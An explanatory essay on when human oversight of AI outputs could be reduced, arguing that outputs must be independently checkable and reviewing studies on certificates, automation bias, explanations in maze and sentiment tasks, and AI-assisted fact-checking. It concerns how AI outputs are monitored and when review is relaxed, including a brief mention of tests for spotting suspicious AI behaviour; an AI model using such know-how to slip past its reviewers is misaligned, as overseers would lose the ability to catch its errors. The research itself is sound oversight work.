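# Independent checkability as a condition for reducing human oversight of AI outputs

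## Checking an answer, redoing the work, and taking it on trust

Human oversight of an AI system means that people review its outputs and can correct or block them. Often a person must review or approve an output before it takes effect, an arrangement called a human in the loop. Review takes time and money, so as AI systems do more work, organisations and lawmakers have more reason to look for conditions under which people could safely review less. One proposed condition is independent checkability. An AI output is independently checkable when a reviewer can confirm or refute it without trusting the system that produced it, and with clearly less effort than redoing the work.

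AI outputs often come with a justification, which here means any text, highlighting or reasoning offered in support of an answer, whether or not it helps anyone check it. Some justifications contain evidence, which is material from outside the system that bears on whether the answer is right, such as a quoted source or a test result. Others only make the answer seem reasonable to accept. The two can look alike on a screen, but a small arithmetic example shows the difference.

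### The number 8051

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether 8051 is prime, and it answers no. A reviewer can redo the work by dividing 8051 by each prime in turn until one leaves no remainder, which happens at the 23rd prime, 83. Or the reviewer can defer, accepting the answer because the system has usually been right about such questions. If the system adds that 8051 = 83 × 97, the reviewer can check the answer with one multiplication, regardless of how the system found the factors.

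The pair of factors is a certificate, extra information that allows a quick and conclusive check. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) sets out a theory of programs that produce a certificate with every output. A separate checker takes the input, the output and the certificate, and accepts or rejects the three together. The checker can be far simpler than the program. In LEDA, a software library, the program that finds the largest possible set of non-overlapping pairs in a network has 280 lines and its checker has 26.

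Checks can be one-sided. If the system offers 83 × 95 as a factorization of 8051, the reviewer can multiply, get 7885, and reject the pair, but still doesn't know whether 8051 is prime. (Certificates of primality also exist, but they are a different kind of object.) Other checks can prove an answer wrong but not right. One is casting out nines, an old schoolroom test that McConnell and colleagues trace back to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra, in which the digits of each number are added up until a single digit remains. For 83 × 97 = 8051, 83 reduces to 2 and 97 to 7, and their product, 14, reduces to 5, as does 8051. A mismatch would prove the multiplication wrong, but a match proves much less, since 8501, with two digits swapped, also reduces to 5. This kind of check is riskier for anyone who hopes to review less, because people act on a pass.

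McConnell and colleagues also rule out two things that resemble certificates. One is a "check" that solves the original problem again, which saves no work. The other is a complete record of the program's computation. Anyone can replay such a record, but it shows that the answer is right only if the program has first been proved correct. The step-by-step logs of AI agents, systems that carry out a task through many actions, closely resemble such records. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies on an agent that operates a computer and found that people who worked from a verbose log of its steps missed small but consequential errors.

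A specification states what a correct output must satisfy, and a check against it can miss any error it leaves out. For example, if a test of a sorting program checks only that the output list is in order, a program that drops half the entries can pass.

The difference in effort between checking an answer and redoing the work depends on the task and the reviewer. Someone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² has the factors at once and hardly needs the certificate. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that on BrowseComp, a benchmark that has AI systems search the web for obscure facts, the model GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer and 18 to verify one. Both figures measure the machine's effort, not a person's. On other tasks, checking can take as much effort as redoing the work, or more. *A Visionary Look at Vibe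 Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's logic. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, claims that the tasks for which AI is most useful are exactly those without a bounded check. That seems too strong for mathematics in a form that a computer can verify, but it fits a great deal of professional work.

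*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) is best known for the theory that only explanations that allow verification help decision-makers. Fok and Weld also accept that a person may sensibly defer to a system with a better record than their own. But someone who always defers makes all of the system's mistakes, so this policy cannot achieve complementary performance, where a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone.

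### Four ways to relax oversight

"Less oversight" can mean four different things, and evidence for one of them may be no use for another.

*The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, reports that when a tool gave no confidence signal, reviewers had no basis for skipping any of its outputs. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share of outputs needing review to 49%, and errors stayed within the error limit in 17 of 20 configurations. When the tool also verified its own work, the share fell to 44%, but errors exceeded the limit.

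Reviewers can also look less deeply, for example by multiplying two factors instead of searching for them. The organisation can use less expert reviewers, since a child who can multiply can check the factors of 8051. It can also use fewer reviewers, and the dispute over AI in breast screening is about whether a second human reader is still necessary. Finally, a government can let the user's review replace an outside regulator's, as American law does for some medical software if a clinician can review the basis of its advice.

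Certificates justify some reductions in oversight better than others. McConnell and colleagues stress that an accepted certificate shows that the program worked on this input, but not that it will work on the next. Certificates therefore support shallower review by less expert people, as long as every output is still checked. They don't justify skipping the check on later outputs because earlier ones passed. A computer can check every output, in which case people may review very little.

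### What review is worth

Take an AI system that is right on 90 of every 100 outputs. A reviewer who accepts everything leaves 10% errors, the same as no review, although each output now carries a person's approval. Rejecting at random does no better. Let the reviewer accept a share *a* of the right outputs and a share *b* of the wrong ones. The error rate among accepted outputs is then

10*b* / (90*a* + 10*b*),

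and it falls below 10% only if *b* is smaller than *a*. A reviewer who accepts 95% of the right outputs and 60% of the wrong ones passes 85.5 and 6 of them, which leaves about 6.6% errors. If the outputs are checkable and the 60% drops to 5%, half a wrong output gets through on average and the rate is about 0.6%. The system itself is no more accurate than before.

Some experiments have found people accepting wrong outputs even more than 60% of the time. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion or to miss what it fails to flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, uses the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which following a wrong suggestion is a commission error and missing an unflagged problem is an omission error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured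 both in 120 medical students, who prescribed drugs in simulated cases that each contained one dangerous prescription. The students missed the danger in 49.1% of cases without alerts and 8.3% with correct alerts. When the software flagged a safe drug instead of the dangerous one, they missed the danger in 77.8% of cases and withheld the safe drug in 64.3%.

The participants were students using simulated alerts in 2017, so the percentages are weak evidence about clinicians and current AI systems. The set-up is still relevant. The students had a standard drug reference open to them throughout, and the experimenters had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. They could check the outputs, but much of the time they didn't, or their checks did not work.

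Over-reliance is narrower than a high rate of accepted errors. It means accepting a wrong AI output when the person would have judged better unaided, so measuring it requires a comparison with unaided work. In the prescribing experiment, that comparison puts the extra missed dangers at 28.7 percentage points, not 77.8. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is a state of mind. A reviewer can distrust a system and still accept its outputs without checking them, to save time. The opposite failure, rejecting good outputs, is under-reliance, and it accounts for the 4.5 right answers that the reviewer rejects in the model above.

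Those discarded answers cost something, as does the checking. Suppose that redoing one output takes 60 minutes and always gives the right result, that ordinary review takes 20 minutes, that checking a checkable output takes 5, and that reviewers redo whatever they reject. (The times are invented.)

| Policy, per 100 outputs | Minutes of work | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 10 |
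| Ordinary review | 2,510 | 6 |
| Check of checkable outputs | 1,340 | 0.5 |
| Redo everything | 6,000 | 0 |

Whether review is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, which can also be measured in minutes. Ordinary review takes 2,510 minutes and prevents four errors, so it beats no review only if an error does more than about 628 minutes of harm. But redoing everything beats ordinary review once an error does more than about 582 minutes of harm, so with these numbers ordinary review is never the best choice. Skipping review is better when errors do little harm, and redoing the work is better when they do more. Checking the checkable outputs becomes worthwhile at about 141 minutes of harm per error and remains the best policy until the harm reaches some 155 hours.

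Real review can be slower than that. *GDPval (2025)*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, reports that an expert's review of one output took 109 minutes and cost $86 on average. The savings from using a model shrank considerably once the time to review outputs and redo failed ones was counted.

The system's accuracy also affects whether checking saves time. If the system is right 99 times in 100, checking every output saves time only when an error would waste at least about 15 hours. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates the error rate below which checking is no longer worthwhile. In his example, a reviewer needs an average of five minutes to find a defect and ten to repair it, while a missed defect wastes 600 minutes later. Checking then takes more time than it saves if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. But nobody knows a system's error rate without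 auditing it, and establishing a rate that low with 95% confidence requires auditing 352 drafts of the same kind and finding no defects. Lijo also tested what happens when a reviewer is wrong about the rate. He had an AI reviewer check briefs containing nine figures each, and told it that the drafting system erred ten times less often than it did. The reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it had the true rate, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test doesn't show whether people would react as sharply.

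The party that reviews an answer is often not the one harmed by an error, though the discussion so far has assumed that it is. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and verify the result, or delegate it without checking, and who weighs their own effort against their own loss from failure. In the model, a slight difference in how well workers catch errors can determine whether they check carefully or not at all, even without bias or misjudgement. The employer's loss from failure may be much larger than the worker's, so a review that is well worth doing from a hospital's point of view may not be worth the effort to the doctor who has to do it.

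### The condition and its rivals

Under the proposal, people may relax oversight of a class of AI outputs only if a reviewer can confirm or refute each output against an adequate specification, without trusting the system and with clearly less effort than redoing the work. Even then, they may relax it only to the extent that a person or a trustworthy program actually carries out the check. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for reducing oversight safely, since one error in two hundred outputs may still be far too many where a single error kills a patient. Fluent reasoning, the system's own confidence and, most controversially, a long record of being right don't substitute for the check.

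One rival view is that nobody needs to be able to check a given answer if a proper trial has shown that the system errs rarely, or less often than the people it would replace. Fok and Weld give the extreme case of a person who is right 60% of the time and a system that is right 99.999% of the time, where it would be perverse for the person not to defer. But such a record is hard to get, and it is hard to know whether it still holds when the patients, the software version or the questions change.

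The other rival view is that human review is too unreliable to serve as a safeguard, even when outputs can be checked. Its supporters can point to the students who had the drug reference at hand, and can argue that the 5% in the numerical model describes what a check makes possible, not what tired people do. They would rather ask whether a system is fit for use at all than appoint someone to catch its mistakes. The objection is weaker when a computer runs the check, because nobody has to stay alert, but a person still has to decide what the computer should check for.

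## Mazes and sentiment labels: when explanations help people catch errors

The students in the prescribing experiment could look up every alert, yet they missed most of the dangers when the software was wrong. This may be because people skip a check that takes nearly as much effort as the task itself. Experiments from 2020 to 2023 tested this idea with AI systems that explained their answers. Those systems are long out of date, and in the maze experiments the researchers simulated the AI, so the results are evidence about people, not about what AI can do now.

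### Highlighted words in reviews

By 2020 many experiments had found that people decide more accurately when an AI system explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. The explanations may have improved people's accuracy simply by persuading them to defer to the more accurate AI.

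Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 for each version of each task. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for whichever option the AI had chosen, right or wrong. Participants judging reviews earned 5 cents per correct answer and a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

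On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding highlights gave 88%, a difference that chance could explain, and explanations brought no significant gain on average on the other tasks either. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

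On book reviews, highlights raised accuracy by 5% where the AI was wrong. Later papers therefore overgeneralize when they cite this study, as they often do, as proof that explanations make people accept right and wrong answers alike. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes unaided and then learned to rely on the AI less. They also tried highlighting words for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they could doubt an answer without knowing the right one.

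### Paths through mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that the choice of tasks explained such results. Judging a review's sentiment is easy, so highlights save little effort, and an argument about a logic question can be as hard to assess as the question itself. The researchers chose mazes because they could vary the difficulty of the problem and the difficulty of the check separately.

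Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five online maze experiments with 731 people. Each maze measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares and had four possible exits, only one of them real. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error. The researchers counted every accepted wrong answer as over-reliance, whether or not the person would have found the right exit alone.

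In the first experiment, 340 people worked with or without the highlighted path. Without it, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where following a line is much quicker than searching for the exit. It made no clear difference in small mazes or in medium ones, where the researchers had also predicted an effect.

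They then gave another 170 people the same path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which a reader has to map onto the maze word by word. These people accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who got no explanation. In a small exploratory trial, the highlighted path turned blue as soon as it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but each saw only three wrong answers, for a total of 45 decisions.

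The last two experiments involved money. In one, 114 people worked on large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. In the other, another 76 people chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits with an explanation as well. They gave up about 19 more credits for highlights than for written directions, and about 17 more for highlights in medium mazes than in small ones.

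Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by proposing that people weigh effort against benefit. A person can solve the maze, check the AI's path, or accept its answer. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. An explanation gets people to check only if it makes checking much easier than solving, and higher stakes also make them more likely to check. A 50-cent bonus reduced over-reliance, which suggests that it isn't just a fixed habit. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than the task takes to do, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some."

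The maze results may not carry over to ordinary work. The researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible fault and every right answer with a flawless path. Real systems don't guarantee this. The researchers also report that small changes to the interface, such as adding a progress bar, affected the results in pilot tests. Before the mazes, they tried questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs, with the answer highlighted. The effect did not look large, and they stopped both studies early. Many participants said they had just skimmed for key words, so the highlights probably saved them little effort. This fits the cost-benefit account, but it also means the effect failed to appear on a more realistic task.

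### Fok and Weld's theory

Fok and Weld generalize from these findings that an explanation helps someone make a particular decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Explanations of the same form can differ in this respect. *Expandable Abstracts* (Fok, 2023) shows two examples from their paper, both of which use highlighted text. In the first, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so reading that sentence is enough to verify the answer. In the second, an AI labels a film review "positive" and highlights an enthusiastic opening about the special effects. The reviewer later calls the film terrible, which someone would discover only by reading the whole review.

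Fok and Weld collected 29 results from 25 papers to support the theory. For each result, they recorded whether the explanation made verification possible and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Result according to Fok and Weld | Entries | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Better than either alone, with an explanation that people could verify | 5 | Trivia, questions about Wikipedia, two sets of multiple-choice questions, mazes |
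| Better than either alone, but also without the explanation | 3 | Sentiment, logic questions, image classification |
| Not better than either alone | 21 | Among others, fake reviews, reoffending, income, apartment prices, sepsis treatment |

All five successes involved verifiable explanations, and none of the other 24 entries did. But two of the five are doubtful. Bansal and colleagues point out that the trivia study did not report the AI's exact accuracy on the questions used, and the study described the AI as better than top trivia players. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared people who saw highlights with people who saw only the AI's answer, but did not test whether either group beat both the AI alone and people alone.

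A bigger problem is that the table doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the task. Six of the 21 failures concern stock prices, lending, pretrial detention or reoffending, where perhaps no explanation could have let people verify the answer. The table therefore can't show that a better explanation would have helped. The maze experiments are artificial, but they are stronger evidence on this point because they varied the explanation while keeping the task the same.

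Fok and Weld give two reasons why most explanations fail to expose errors. First, an AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review, so its explanation raises no suspicion. Second, an AI can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose it diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor has good grounds to doubt the diagnosis, but the patient may still have cancer, so rejecting it could be a mistake. A doctor who suspends judgement has to read the scan from scratch, so the explanation saves no time. In the maze experiments, the AI could not be right for the wrong reason, because a path through a wall always meant a wrong exit.

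If the maze task changes slightly, a valid path may not be enough to check the AI's answer. Suppose the question is which of three exits has the shortest route from the start, and the AI draws a path to one of them. The person can confirm that the path is open but learns nothing about the other two exits. Fok and Weld conjecture that this explanation would not help, whereas drawing the shortest path to all three exits would. Three paths are enough if the maze has no loops, because each exit then has only one route and the person can compare their lengths. In a maze with loops, the person still has to trust that the AI hasn't missed a shorter route. A program could prove that it hasn't by labelling every square with its distance from the start, but a 50 × 50 maze has 2,500 squares, and checking the labels by hand would take about as long as searching the maze.

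Much research on explanations has instead pursued faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. The factors of 8051 would still be a certificate if the system had guessed the answer first. A list of all the numerical weights in a large linear model is entirely faithful, but nobody can use it to confirm an answer. Faithfulness is more useful for finding faults in a model or predicting how it will do on new cases, so it may well matter to an organisation that wants to review fewer of a system's outputs.

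### A system that is right one time in ten

If people can check answers perfectly, even a very poor AI can help them. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but always gives an explanation that shows whether it is right. A person accepts its right answers and does the other 90% alone. Someone who is 80% accurate unaided then reaches

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%,

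and someone who is 50% accurate reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. (Fok and Weld devised the example to show that two people can rely on an AI equally well and still differ greatly in accuracy.)

The sums assume that the person does equally well on the images the AI gets right and on the rest. The gain is zero if the AI succeeds only on images the person would have got right anyway, and the full ten points if it succeeds only on images the person would have got wrong. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, there were fewer book reviews than beer reviews that people found hard and the AI got right, which may be why AI help improved results less on book reviews.

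The gain also depends on the person catching nearly all of the AI's wrong answers. If the 80% accurate person accepts just 5% of them, accuracy falls to 78.4%, which is worse than working alone. The break-even point is about 2.8%. It is this low because the AI gives nine wrong answers for every right one, so accepting even a small share of the wrong answers can lower accuracy more than the right answers raise it.

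The AI also doesn't save much work. The person still has to do 90 of every 100 images, and checking all 100 answers saves time only if a check takes less than a tenth as long as the task. Checkability can make a bad system safe to use, but an organisation that wants to reduce human effort also needs the system to be right fairly often.

### Is the theory more than a truism?

Fok and Weld concede that their theory "may appear self-evident", and it partly is. If verifying an answer means finding out whether it is correct, then an explanation that allows this will help. The theory could become circular if researchers called an explanation verifiable because it had helped. Fok and Weld knew the published outcomes when they filled in both columns of their table, and some of their judgements are debatable. For instance, two entries concern written arguments about multiple-choice questions on long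 texts. Fok and Weld rate the arguments as verifiable in the study where people could interact with the AI and did better, and as unverifiable in the other.

The remedy is to measure how easy the checking is before looking at the results. The maze experiments come close to this, because the researchers registered most of their predictions in advance, based on maze size and the form of the explanation. Their prediction about medium mazes failed, which shows that the data could have contradicted them. A blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, presents work with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun that goes further. They propose to use statistical decision theory to define an explanation's intended use, and to work out the range of performance that a task allows. An experiment could then distinguish useless explanations from useful ones that people ignore.

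Some questions have no settled answer, such as which of two designs is more attractive. Fok and Weld draw on psychologists who study groups and distinguish tasks with a demonstrably correct answer from matters of judgement, on which a group can only reach agreement. The theory has little to offer on matters of judgement, since nobody can measure whether people have become more accurate. Someone can still check the factual claims in an argument about the designs, but confirming them all would not confirm the conclusion.

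Predictions differ because they do turn out right or wrong, but only after the decision has been made. Two people may submit identical loan applications, and one may repay while the other defaults. No explanation available on the day of the decision could show which one would repay. A loan officer can check that the income on the form is correct, and an auditor can compare thousands of past predictions with what happened. But neither check confirms the prediction about a particular applicant, so that prediction is not independently checkable.

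Recent studies with language models mostly fit the theory. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed more errors with AI-written explanations than with passages retrieved from the source.

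Palod and colleagues tested how people judge answers they can't verify. They gave 125 high school graduates eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. With an explanation that argued for the answer, both figures rose, to 74.0% and 58.0%. With arguments for and against, people accepted 67.7% of the right answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones. People who read the model's raw reasoning accepted 75.0% of the right answers and 54.0% of the wrong ones, so they accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that the raw reasoning also persuades people without informing them.

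Each of these rates is based on only about 100 judgements, so the seven-point drop in accepted errors could easily be chance. If it is real, arguments on both sides helped people who supposedly had no way to check. Perhaps an objection pointed them to a single step they could check, in which case the theory still holds, but with a fairly loose definition of verification. General suspicion is a less likely explanation, because it should also have led people to reject more right answers, and they rejected fewer.

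## Fact-checking with quoted sources or with the AI system's reasoning

Palod and colleagues gave people exam answers that they had no means of verifying, but anyone with a search engine can check a factual claim, such as that strawberries contain vitamin C. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested how well people judge factual sentences with and without help from an AI rater. Some people saw only the quotations the AI rater had found, while others also saw its reasoning and verdicts. The researchers also let the AI rater decide most of the sentences without human review, which makes it possible to count the errors it made on those sentences.

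### How the AI rater voted

The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each of the 1,918 sentences accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence on each one, and picked out relevant quotations. It then wrote a short argument and a verdict for each claim, and a verdict for the whole sentence. A simple program discarded any run in which a quotation did not match the search results word for word, or in which an argument cited no quotation. People could therefore rely on the wording of the quotations, but not on the AI having chosen them fairly.

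The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence, and on average about 33 runs passed the program's checks. The most common verdict among those runs became the AI's answer, and the share of them that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 30 of 33 runs call a sentence accurate, the confidence is 0.91. These scores roughly matched how often the AI was right.

The AI rater was right on 87.7% of all the sentences. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. The researchers then had people decide the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and left the other 1,638 to the AI. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, because the majority vote was right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences and the AI on only 60.5%. When people could see the AI's quotations while judging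 those 280 sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

The researchers picked the 0.62 threshold because it worked about best on these same 1,918 sentences, and they did not test it on new ones. The gain may be smaller on other sentences, although a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

### Quotations, reasoning and verdicts

Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, with about 72 people in each, to find out what kind of help worked on the hard sentences. One group worked without help. The others saw search results alone, search results with selected quotations, a debate between two AI outputs, or various combinations of quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. Everyone who got help also read warnings that the AI could be wrong. The table gives people's individual accuracy in five of the conditions.

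| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

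Quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right, but lowered their accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because people without help judged the same sentences better. Verdicts with confidence scores also caused over-reliance, even without reasoning. Reasoning without a verdict, or a verdict alone, lowered accuracy on the AI's mistakes by amounts that could be due to chance.

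Quotations did no harm when the AI had reached the wrong verdict. Jain and colleagues suggest this is because the AI sometimes found the right passage but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who reads only the passage can still draw the right conclusion, without the risk of being misled by the AI's argument.

The evidence of harm from reasoning and verdicts is strong (p < 0.001), but the evidence that quotations help is weaker. The comparison between quotations and no help had a p-value of 0.023 and was one of nine such comparisons, so the advantage of quotations could be due to chance. Quotations did clearly better than the debate and verdicts with confidence scores, but not clearly better than the other kinds of help.

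Quotations also don't allow a full check. Under the study's rules, a claim counted as accurate if no reputable source contradicted it. A single quotation from a reputable source can therefore refute a claim, but supporting quotations can't confirm it, however many there are. People must either trust that the AI's search didn't miss a contradiction or search again themselves.

The quotations also did not save time. People were slower with every kind of help than with none, and slowest with search results alone. So although the quotations made review more accurate, they did not make the sentences independently checkable. All of the saving in human effort came from the sentences that people never saw.

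Quotations can save time when the alternative is reading a long document. Irons and colleagues had 162 people check answers that an AI had extracted from science articles, and 70% of the answers were correct. People took 45.8 seconds per answer with the full article and 33.0 seconds with three retrieved passages, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. With an AI-written explanation they took 25.4 seconds but accepted 86.5% of the answers. People who saw passages accepted 64.7%, so they were slightly too suspicious. The passages may have saved time here because they replaced most of the reading, while on the open web a list of quotations adds to it.

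Jain and colleagues' debate condition showed people two full AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This prevented over-reliance, but people also gained nothing when the AI was right. They may have ignored the arguments, since the debate had twice as much text as the next longest kind of help. The result is weak evidence against debate in general, because the debate had only one turn and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

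In the maze experiments, a higher bonus reduced over-reliance. Jain and colleagues offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Without AI help, these people did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1%, against 61.4% without a bonus). But those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. The results probably differ because a wrong path in a maze visibly crosses a wall, while an argument based on misread sources has no such obvious sign of error, so looking harder at it may not help.

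### Practice

In a later round, people from the same pool had more fact-checking experience. Without help, they were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the hard ones, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Showing everything, including verdicts and confidence scores, reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to 70.0%.

This makes the 91.3% result less impressive. It came from people with quotations who could have taken part in the earlier rounds, while the 89.3% result came from unaided people in the first round. Individually, the people with quotations were right on 75.1% of the hard sentences, only a point more than practised people without help. When the researchers divided the work between the AI and practised people, overall accuracy was 90.3% without quotations and 90.5% with them. Each sentence got fewer ratings in this last round,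 which makes a majority vote less reliable, so the figures aren't fully comparable. Still, much of the apparent two-point gain from quotations may have come from practice, as Jain and colleagues partly acknowledge.

An organisation might therefore improve review as much by using experienced reviewers as by providing better evidence. It would also have to retest its tools as its reviewers improve, since help that is harmless to a beginner can make an experienced reviewer perform worse.

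### The sentences nobody reviewed

People reviewed only about 15% of the sentences. The AI's verdicts on the other 1,638 were accepted because its answers were mostly consistent, regardless of how easily anyone could have checked them.

The reported accuracies imply that about 125 of these unreviewed verdicts, or one in 13, were wrong. They account for roughly three quarters of the errors behind the 91.3% overall accuracy, so even perfect human judgement on the hard sentences would have raised it only to about 93.5%. Running the AI rater more often would not necessarily expose these errors, because a model that misreads the same web page every time will give a wrong verdict with high confidence.

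Replacing the AI's verdicts with people's votes on all the sentences would have led to more errors. By the same arithmetic, a majority vote of people without help would have been wrong on 13% to 18% of the 1,638 sentences, depending on which of the study's figures for human accuracy one uses, while the AI was wrong on fewer than 8%. Even with AI help, people who judged the whole set were less accurate than the AI.

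Here, people relaxed oversight based on calibrated confidence, and the results were better than when humans reviewed everything. This is a problem for the view that people may relax oversight only where they can check each output.

One reply is that people recruited online are a low standard of comparison. Trained fact-checkers would presumably have caught many of the 125 errors, and one wrong verdict in 13 is far too many for medical advice. Another reply is that calibration also needs checking. Trained people had to label each of the 1,918 sentences three times before the researchers could know that the confidence scores were informative. Somebody would have to label a new sample whenever the model or the kind of question changed. So confidence scores can justify less review only for outputs that somebody can check, at least in a sample and at some expense.

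That is a much weaker requirement than a quick check of every output. The check seems unnecessary if an organisation only wants a low average error rate. It matters more when a single error can do serious harm, because a confidence score doesn't show which one of 13 verdicts that look equally safe is wrong.

Confidence is also not always informative. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with Jain as lead author, divided 1,586 questions between people and the model GPT-5-mini. This time the researchers chose the thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 952. The AI alone was right on 68.9% and the combination on 69.3%, a difference of about four questions. The study was much too small to distinguish this from chance.

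People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so there was less to gain than before. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions these were. On three tests of spotting deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In two of those tests, people and the AI tended to make different mistakes, so human review could have been especially useful, but the confidence scores could not show which cases people should review.

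Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. When people saw the AI's two likeliest answers, with a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. In the second method, the AI broke each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. This did not improve results on the deception tests. For instance, when a conversation included gardening advice, the AI produced questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people could have answered them all correctly without considering possible deception.

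### Links that people don't open

Jain and colleagues put the quotations on the screen next to the sentence. AI products often provide links instead, and people may not follow them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people deal with false AI answers. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the answers, but few measured whether people checked them. Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding, because someone can consult a source and still miss the error.

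*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) recorded whether participants checked the answers they were given. The researchers gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot test answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound plausible.

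When answers came with links, people opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time, depending on the kind of answer, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. Links still seemed to help. People accepted 78.2% of wrong answers given alone and 68.2% of those given with links. When an explanation accompanied the links, nearly all of this benefit disappeared, and people accepted 76.9%.

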